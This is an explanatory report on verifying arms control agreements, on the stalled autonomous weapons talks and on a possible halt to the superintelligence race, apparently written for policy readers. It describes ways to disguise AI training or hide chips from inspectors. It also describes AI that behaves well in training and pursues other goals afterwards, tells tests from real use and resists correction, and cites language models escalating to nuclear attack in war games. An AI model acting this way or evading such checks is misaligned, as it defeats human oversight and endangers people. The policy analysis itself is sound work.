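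A rough calculation shows how much difference it made whether there were seven inspections a year or three. Suppose the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and the inspectors chose which to visit at random. They would have a 10 percent chance of visiting the test site with seven inspections and a 4 percent chance with three. If five of the tremors were tests, as they might be in a serious effort to develop a new warhead, the chances of visiting at least one test site would rise to 42 and 20 percent. Seven inspections were clearly better, but three would still have made cheating risky. The governments settled the matter by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

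Detection of nuclear tests has improved greatly. The monitoring network built for the 1996 test-ban treaty recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. The treaty has still not entered into force, so doubts about verification were evidently not the only obstacle.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most thorough inspection systems of any treaty. Members declare their weapons, their old weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched countries destroy their stockpiles, and before the Covid-19 pandemic they visited about 240 civilian plants a year. Like the nuclear inspections in Iraq, these routine inspections check only what a country declares, and Syria did not declare everything.

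Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, at short notice. The host has no right to refuse, although it may cover up sensitive equipment and keep the inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. In that time it could truck away shells but perhaps not remove every chemical trace. As Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no member has ever used this right. A government that demanded an inspection would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might give away its source if its accusation was right. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but probably less than it once did, because nobody has carried it out in nearly 30 years.

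Negotiators spent six years drafting similar rules for biological weapons. Under their protocol, countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made short visits to check the declarations and could have investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

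The two American objections can both be true when a technology is dual-use. A brief visit to a vaccine plant might give away a valuable manufacturing process without showing whether the staff also planned to grow anthrax. Supporters replied that a cheat would at least have to keep up a convincing cover story in front of experts, which the secret Soviet programme had never had to do.

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to consider verification again. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. It missed its target of agreeing on an inspection system by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, which did not yet exist. At the start of 2026 the convention had no inspectors. Its members exchange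 annual reports on their laboratories, but many never send one. Their next full review is due by the end of 2027.

### Reports from insiders and citizens

A secret programme needs staff, any of whom may reveal it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, wanted national laws that would give citizens the right and the duty to report violations of a disarmament treaty. He called this societal verification. It works better against larger programmes. If each participant has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the programme in a given year, a programme with 1,000 people has a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, while one with 50 people has a 5 percent chance.

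Real conspirators do not decide independently whether to talk, and a police state can frighten all of them at once. The Soviet germ weapons programme was large, yet no one exposed it in detail until a defector described it in 1989. Democracies also punish people who reveal secrets. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, for 18 years after he gave a British newspaper photographs of its nuclear weapons plant in 1986.

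Scher suggests anonymous channels, large rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. American financial regulation offers a model for the rewards. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid over $2 billion to people who reported fraud, giving each of them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collected.

Outsiders can also help. In 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly exposed a uranium enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a network of non-governmental researchers whose reports have become the main independent check on the landmine treaty. Monitoring of this kind works for mines because they injure people in places that researchers can visit, but a citizen walking past a laboratory or a data centre cannot see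 what is being done inside. Reports can also be mistaken or malicious, so they work best when inspectors have the right to follow them up.

### Checking who fired

Inspectors cannot confirm that a drone's software has no autonomous mode, so Gubrud and Altmann proposed that armies keep evidence that a person ordered each attack. Investigators could examine this evidence after a suspicious attack.

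The operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes from physical keys belonging to the operator and the responsible commander. The army would keep this record. A device attached to the console would calculate a hash of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit, and store it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box" because its design would be public. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes but could learn nothing about the attack from them.

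A second glass box on the weapon would receive the hash from the console and note when the weapon fired. If somebody later suspected that a machine had chosen the target, the treaty organisation could ask the army for the record, check it against the stored hash, and confirm that the order came before the shot.

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the attack, but not that the video was genuine or that the operator did more than press a button when the software suggested it. The system also does nothing to stop a government from preparing an autonomous mode in secret and switching it on in a major war. Gubrud and Altmann answered that an army would need large-scale tests before it could rely on such weapons, and that these tests would be hard to hide. They also wanted soldiers to have a legal duty to refuse to take part in violations and to report them.

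Altmann (2024) returned to secure records in *Verification Is Possible*, by which time around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft and around 30 produced them. Secure records suit large drones with permanent control stations much better than the cheap attack drones used in Ukraine. The glass box on each attack drone would explode with it, leaving investigators with only the half of the evidence stored at the console.

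### What inspectors could check in AI

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with the specialised chips needed for training, the process of producing a model by running enormous amounts of data through it. Unlike software, chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, power and cool. Inspectors would need to know that owners are using declared chips as they say, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones.

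| What inspectors would observe | What they could learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many AI chips exist and who bought them | Feasible now with the manufacturers' cooperation |
| Buildings, cooling equipment and electricity supply | Where large data centres are | Works for large sites that nobody is hiding |
| Power use of chips | Whether they are training a model | Promising laboratory tests |
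| Data passing between chips | Whether they ran the declared job | Needs new devices and analysis |
| Logs kept by the chips themselves | What software they ran | Some features exist, but not secure enough against a government |
| Records of training runs | How a company produced a model | Needs protection against forged records |
| Staff, offices and internal messages | What a company is working on | Feasible now if governments allow it |

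Chip production is the easiest place to start because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if tracking failed.

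Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 percent of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten suspect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work to identify owners. That is enough for 100 hidden data centres with 10,000 chips each.

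Whether a data centre can be found depends largely on its size. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022) draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's, and an installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity bills can't reliably identify a data centre either, since cryptocurrency mines and factories also draw a steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government that tried hard to hide its chips might conceal 10,000 of them, or conceivably 100,000.

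Small sites matter if the limit on training is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 1,000 of them would reach that limit in about 29 days, and the 100 in the container would reach it in under ten months. The proposal would therefore require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, a number that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could enforce that rule at known sites, but no known method would find every cluster that small.

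### Watching the chips work

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing. During training, the chips repeatedly process a batch of data and then update the model together, which gives their activity a regular rhythm. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which an external probe measured the power use of one Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, a program distinguished training from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

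The experimenters then tried four ways of disguising training. A detector trained on disguises other than the one being tested still caught at least 99 percent of the training runs for three of the four. It caught a smaller share for the fourth, and a government would have more time and money to look for other disguises. A whole data centre is also noisier than one chip, because many jobs run at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a detector that looks for the rhythm of training in the building's total power use, and estimates how much an operator would have to spend to hide it. The evidence so far comes from simulated data centres.

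*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared computing job. Inspectors could add these devices to existing data centres, whereas security features inside the chips would reveal more but might require new chips. Either way, each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment and that it was not being used to steal its models. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the tools have yet to be built and tested against attack. Until that work is done, the researchers expect that a determined government could get around the chip-based methods.

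Inspectors can also check training records. A company can save copies of its model at intervals during training, and inspectors can repeat the work for a random sample of intervals to see whether they get the same result. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, 60 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent are false, the chance falls to 45 percent, and inspectors need about 300 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. They would also compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done, in case the company had left out a whole project. The main unsolved difficulty is that a company could design its data or code so that a forbidden run passes as a permitted one.

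### Inspectors in the building

Some supporters of a slowdown think governments don't need to wait for any of this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors would read messages, code and experiment logs, question employees, and use AI to search for violations. The companies already record much of this information for their own purposes. The American nuclear regulator provides a domestic precedent, having stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

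Inspectors with this much access could enforce detailed rules that a power meter could not, such as a ban on letting AI design its successors. But a rival's inspectors would learn nearly everything a company knew. AI Frontiers replies that spies can already steal most of these secrets. That may be true of many research ideas, but a government would still hesitate to hand over the rest, especially if the company also worked for its armed forces. Soviet and American warhead inspections are also an imperfect precedent, because they worked by strictly limiting what inspectors could see.

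Interviews reveal less. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at a site, and Baker and colleagues consider interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary spying the methods closest to ready. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Lie detectors would not settle whether someone is telling the truth, because scientists have never established that the devices reliably identify liars.

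Daley warns that using AI to search inspection data for violations will catch more of them but can also reveal more of a rival's secrets, which gives the rival reason to provide less data. He thinks the United States and China might more easily agree to declare large training runs in advance than to limit them, since each would at least avoid being surprised.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

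Even a good inspection system may become inadequate during a pause. Gan modelled two countries that both stop developing more capable AI but keep acquiring chips. The leader starts six months ahead. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because its early progress comes mostly from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

If the follower secretly restarts during a mutual pause, the leader has until the follower catches up to notice and respond. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, but the number of chips doubles every six months, so a project that restarts later moves faster. After a year of pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7. The gap between the two countries' models would not have changed, so the leader may not feel any less safe.

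Inspectors do not have to be certain of catching a violation to deter it. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side catches it in time, an open race follows. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the chance of timely detection is at least 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then no more than about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1). Keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more work, and costs more, as the time to respond shrinks. If the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, monitoring would cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains by not racing, so the countries would stop paying for it.

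| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | Never |

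The last row matters because an agreement between equals is often thought to be the most natural kind. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make such an agreement possible.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. A nervous government might not accept that risk, even if cheating were a bad gamble in theory. The threat to resume racing can also fail. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that level the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a violation by racing, so the threat deters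 nobody until safety research has made a race less dangerous. With those risks, the agreement could hold only between about month 6 and month 10.

The shrinking comes from growth in the number of chips, so in this model an agreement that also froze that number would stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production because they would have only a handful of factories to watch. Better algorithms would still be a problem because they let the same chips do more. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, a project that required 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. Satellites can spot the site such a project needs today, but the smaller site would look like an ordinary commercial building.

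Stopping that progress would require limits on research, which are harder to check than limits on chips. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half the innovations behind two leading models of 2024 with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger, more visible cluster. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the field, and inspectors could interview many of them. Such interviews are becoming less useful as AI takes over more of the research. Inspectors could monitor declared AI systems that do research more closely than they could decently monitor people, but a hidden project that relied on AI would have fewer employees who might report it.

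## Why is there no treaty on autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty whose members decide by consensus. About 100 countries want binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel do not, and any one of them can block an agreement. The war in Ukraine has also given armies strong reasons to let software handle more of each attack.

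### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A person switches on an autonomous weapon, which then attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a stored description. The person may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target is not autonomous, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

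Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives two old examples of autonomous weapons: anti-personnel mines and the systems that defend warships against missiles. Sailors supervise these systems but do not approve each shot. In an interview in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Gisel called the risks at sea relatively limited because an incoming missile is easy to recognise. He worried more about loitering munitions, which fly around looking for a target, such as an enemy radar, and dive onto it. The radar might be on a building that civilians also use.

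Many of the drones in Ukraine are harder to classify. A pilot picks out a tank, and software takes over for the final approach. In December 2025, government experts in Geneva provisionally agreed to define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Read literally, this definition excludes a drone whose pilot chose the tank. But if the software can pick another tank when it loses sight of the first, the drone arguably becomes autonomous, and a software update could add that ability.

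### Why armies remove the operator

A remotely controlled drone needs a radio link to its pilot. Jamming is often worst near the target, so armies want software that can finish the attack after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. If a drone costs $500 and the software and its chip add $100, each hit costs about $3,300 without the software, at a 15 percent hit rate, and $800 with it, at a 75 percent hit rate.

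If the enemy responds by jamming from further away, the software has to take over earlier, and eventually it has to find the target by itself. A pilot can stay in control if the drone trails a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect, and Russia and Ukraine have both flown such drones since 2024. But the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag.

Speed matters most in defence. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, a gun can stop at most six drones a minute. If 30 arrive in that minute, at least 24 get through. Software that fires accurately every two seconds could stop them all. The attacker then has a reason to send more drones, or faster ones, which leaves a person even less time to approve each shot.

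Mass production adds to the pressure to automate. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap. Each drone normally needs its own pilot, so a wave of 1,000 drones needs 1,000 pilots. An army that has more drones than pilots will want each person to supervise many. If one person supervises 50 drones and each finds a possible target every five minutes, a request for approval arrives every six seconds. The army can truthfully say that a person approves every attack, but that person has almost no time to check each target.

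In wartime these advantages can create a prisoner's dilemma, because an army gains by automating whether or not its enemy does. Commanders have some reasons to hold back, since an unpredictable weapon may attack their own troops. Countries at peace may be closer to an assurance game, in which each would prefer that nobody had such weapons.

Automation could also make a crisis more dangerous, because two automated forces might start shooting at each other before any commander understood why. Nobody knows how likely this is. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All of them escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear attack. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because the models are now out of date and were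 choosing policies, not guiding drones. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What armies already use

Russia and Ukraine both use drones whose software controls the final approach. There is less evidence of full autonomy. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* says that Russia has reportedly killed people with fully autonomous drones, and that Ukrainian companies are trying to develop swarms. Activists believe that armies have used drones able to choose their own targets in only a few places, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

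The best-known earlier case is from Libya. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government had targeted retreating fighters with Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator. The investigators did not establish that a drone had killed anyone in that mode. Cases like this are hard to settle because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the attack. An army may also exaggerate its technology to impress buyers, or deny using it to avoid blame.

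A definition based on the weapon can miss other ways people give up control. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) notes that the Israeli army used AI to draw up target lists in Gaza. People ordered the strikes, so the system was not an autonomous weapon. But Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target. The army replied that its analysts checked targets independently.

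### From a scientists' committee to the United Nations

In 2009 Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted governments to ban autonomous attack before armies came to rely on it. This was a narrower limit than the one Altmann had proposed in 2005. Human Rights Watch also called for a ban in a 2012 report, and in April 2013 it and other groups launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The coalition had about 180 member organisations by 2021 and now has more than 300.

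The campaigners took the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which governments had banned blinding lasers. Its members held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then created a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they agreed on principles, including that people must remain responsible for the use of these weapons. At the next review conference, in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others opposed binding limits, and the members sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that a campaign representative was already calling the forum a dead end.

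The talks became more productive after 2023, when members told the expert group to draft the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature". This let governments discuss what the rules might contain while still disagreeing about whether the rules should be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it after each session. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

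States could agree on the elements without agreeing on how much a person must do. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a debate over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". An army could satisfy a loose version of this requirement by having an officer decide where and when to launch the weapon, while a strict version would require a person to judge each target.

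### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty no longer want to ban every autonomous weapon. The Red Cross proposes a ban on two kinds: weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and weapons designed or used to attack people. Governments would restrict the rest, for example by limiting what these weapons may attack, how large an area they may search and for how long. Stop Killer Robots proposes much the same, except that it would ban any weapon that people cannot meaningfully control. By December 2021, the Red Cross thought that most governments were ready to accept some version of this approach (ICRC, 2021).

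| Weapon | Likely treatment under the Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them | Ban, because it targets people |
| Weapon that changes its own choice of targets in ways its users cannot foresee | Ban, because it is unpredictable |
| Munition that searches for radars | Permit, with limits on where and how long it searches |
| Ship's defence against missiles | Permit, with a person supervising |

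The proposed ban on targeting people rests partly on the law of war. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes a protected person, and this can happen after someone has launched the weapon but before it fires. Gisel doubts that a machine would detect this. He also objects on moral grounds that such weapons reduce people to data. Both objections are weaker for a weapon that attacks tanks, though it also kills the crew.

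Like the ban on blinding lasers, the proposal would let armies keep many of the systems they already use. But small drones that attack people have become some of the most important weapons in Ukraine, so agreeing not to automate them would be a much larger sacrifice than giving up blinding lasers.

### What the opponents say

The United States argues that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. In 2021 its delegates said a non-binding text could clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour. They have also argued that better sensors and software could reduce civilian deaths. Russia does not want to restrict itself in advance. China says it would support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls a calculated ambiguity, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan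 el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

The American argument is partly right. Armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, so a weapon that attacks indiscriminately is illegal today. But each army judges its own weapons, usually in secret. A drone that reliably killed only enemy soldiers might be legal under existing law, but the Red Cross wants to ban it anyway. Clarifying the law would not settle that moral disagreement.

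Better software might also save civilians, at least when it replaces artillery or a frightened 19-year-old soldier. This is a reason to allow some automation, as the Red Cross would, but it is not evidence that a machine can recognise a surrender.

A government could also refuse a treaty because it expects its rival to cheat. If its army obeyed the treaty and the rival's did not, jamming might disable its remotely controlled drones while the rival's autonomous drones kept working. Supporters of a ban have no complete answer to this problem, since the records Gubrud and Altmann proposed would help only after an attack.

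### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In 2023 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, called on governments to agree on a treaty by 2026. The General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, held its first vote on autonomous weapons that year:

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
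|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals hardly changed, but the resolutions, none of them binding, became stronger. In 2023 the governments in favor declared an "urgent need" to address the problem, and on 29 October 2026 they called for negotiations on rules. The United States, which had voted for the first resolution in 2023, voted against the 2026 resolution, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

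The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva on 16 November. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Campaigners wanted the talks to finish within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement. Ukraine supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

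The 128 members could not agree to negotiate an instrument, so early on Saturday, 21 November, they gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" one instead. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the experts to work out which weapons the law of war could prohibit and which it could only regulate.

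The mandate leaves open whether the result will be binding. The experts may recommend making it a protocol to the convention, which would bind the countries that joined the protocol. But the convention's members would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block it in 2028 as they did in 2026.

Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that Guterres had asked the delegates in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty negotiated, and even concluded, by the end of the year. She told reporters that the path to one was "still open", according to Anews. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down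 mandate". The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

That diplomat had a point. Before the conference, Russia had started a procedural fight to stop the European Union from using the meeting to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Procedural disputes prevented the members from reviewing how well they were following the convention's existing rules, so they might easily have left without any mandate on autonomous weapons.

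### Stay in Geneva or leave?

Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against dangerous AI. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urged frustrated governments to "take the issue elsewhere". They could move the talks to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, or meet on their own, as the governments that banned landmines did in 1997.

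The argument for staying in Geneva is that a treaty made there would be much more likely to include the countries that make and use these weapons. The blinding-laser ban shows that a consensus forum can produce a useful treaty when the military powers accept the result. But powers that object can use the talks to look cooperative while their companies continue work. Two more years of talks is a long time when engineers in Ukraine may change drone software every few weeks.

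The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, combined the two routes. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Governments could do something similar with the experts' draft in 2028, but the opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons include the leading developers, while the three countries that blocked the Arms Trade Treaty were not the world's main arms exporters.

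A majority of countries can write a treaty, but they cannot make the others sign it. For example, the General Assembly also started the negotiations that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty or given up its weapons because of it.

### Would a ban without the main producers matter?

The ban on cluster munitions shows how far a treaty can influence countries that refuse to join it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 2008 treaty banning these weapons, which scatter small bombs, many of which fail to explode and injure civilians later. Even so, the last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, after American exports had shrunk and some investors had turned away. But Russia and Ukraine both used cluster munitions after 2022, and the United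 States sent Ukraine its own from 2023. The treaty affected the United States in peacetime, when the country had little use for the weapons, but had much less effect once a major war began.

Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatise than mines or cluster bombs. Doctors and journalists can show that a mine or a cluster bomb injured a child, but a wound from a drone looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. Commercial pressure on manufacturers may also be weaker. Textron had to keep a production line open for cluster bombs that few customers wanted. A drone company can sell the same aircraft with or without a setting that waits for human approval, so it would lose little by obeying a ban in one market and ignoring it in another.

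A treaty among willing countries could still keep weapons that hunt people out of many armies and police forces that have no urgent need for them. It could also restrict exports of the software and give soldiers and engineers a clear rule to cite when they refuse to help. In October 2026, France and 49 other countries described human control over the use of force as urgent. If large European buyers joined a ban, manufacturers would at least have a reason to design drones that work well with a person in control, for example by building better links that resist jamming.

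Ukraine can support a protocol in Geneva knowing that nothing will pass without Russia's consent. A treaty made without Russia would be harder to support, because Ukraine would have to decide whether to give up weapons that its enemy would keep. Finland and the Baltic states faced the same choice over landmines and left the treaty banning them.

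## Could a race to superintelligence be stopped?

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so stopping the race to build it would not require armies to give up something they already use, as campaigners against autonomous weapons are asking them to do. Some of the people trying to build superintelligence also think it could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. He and his competitors keep trying to build it partly because each expects the others to continue anyway.

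### Who is racing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the US lead over China at about seven months. In September, President Trump claimed a lead of a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The size of its lead determines how long the United States could stop alone without falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

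Company leaders often say they would prefer to go more slowly. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because superintelligence would come even without him. If these leaders are sincere, they are in an assurance game, though a company that intended to race could say the same things.

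It is less clear that the two governments are racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that the US government has let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The tighter chip rules of November 2026 weaken that evidence.

The race may also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Better AI would then help to build still better AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that factories and offices would still be slow to put even brilliant ideas into practice. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If that forecast is right, a treaty that took as long to negotiate as the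 Chemical Weapons Convention would come much too late.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks for a country that races to superintelligence: coming second, war, and the loss of human control.

War could start by miscalculation. Nobody can count AI the way rivals count missiles, or measure its abilities reliably, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they were stronger. One might not know that the other had already broken into its military computers. A government that was falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack had killed its leaders. Taiwan is an obvious place for a crisis to begin, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is disputed.

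Losing control of a superintelligence would harm the winner of the race too. Developers train an AI by rewarding what it does, but cannot see why it does it. A system may therefore behave well in training and pursue something else afterwards, and recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more power and is not switched off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. Racing increases the risk by leaving less time and money for safety research and by making rivals reluctant to share what they learn.

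A government's view of how likely a superintelligence is to escape human control can change the game it is playing. Suppose the government values an obedient superintelligence of its own at 100, mutual restraint at 70, a rival's obedient superintelligence at 20 and an uncontrolled one at 0. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning.

| What happens | Value if the winner has a 10% risk of losing control | Value if the risk is 40% |
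|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 90 | 60 |
| Both restrain themselves | 70 | 70 |
| Both race | 54 | 36 |
| It restrains itself alone | 18 | 12 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below 30 percent and an assurance game if it is above. Two governments with identical values could therefore disagree about a treaty because only one of them believes the warnings. Good evidence about the risk might do more to make restraint possible than more promises would.

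Even rivals that keep racing would gain by sharing some safety research, since neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think this kind of help could succeed even if more ambitious proposals fail. But some safety research also makes AI more useful, and a government may hesitate to share it with a competitor.

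### A ban until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for the work and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including many researchers and public figures. The statement did not explain how to enforce the ban.

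Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published a draft agreement the next month. It would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
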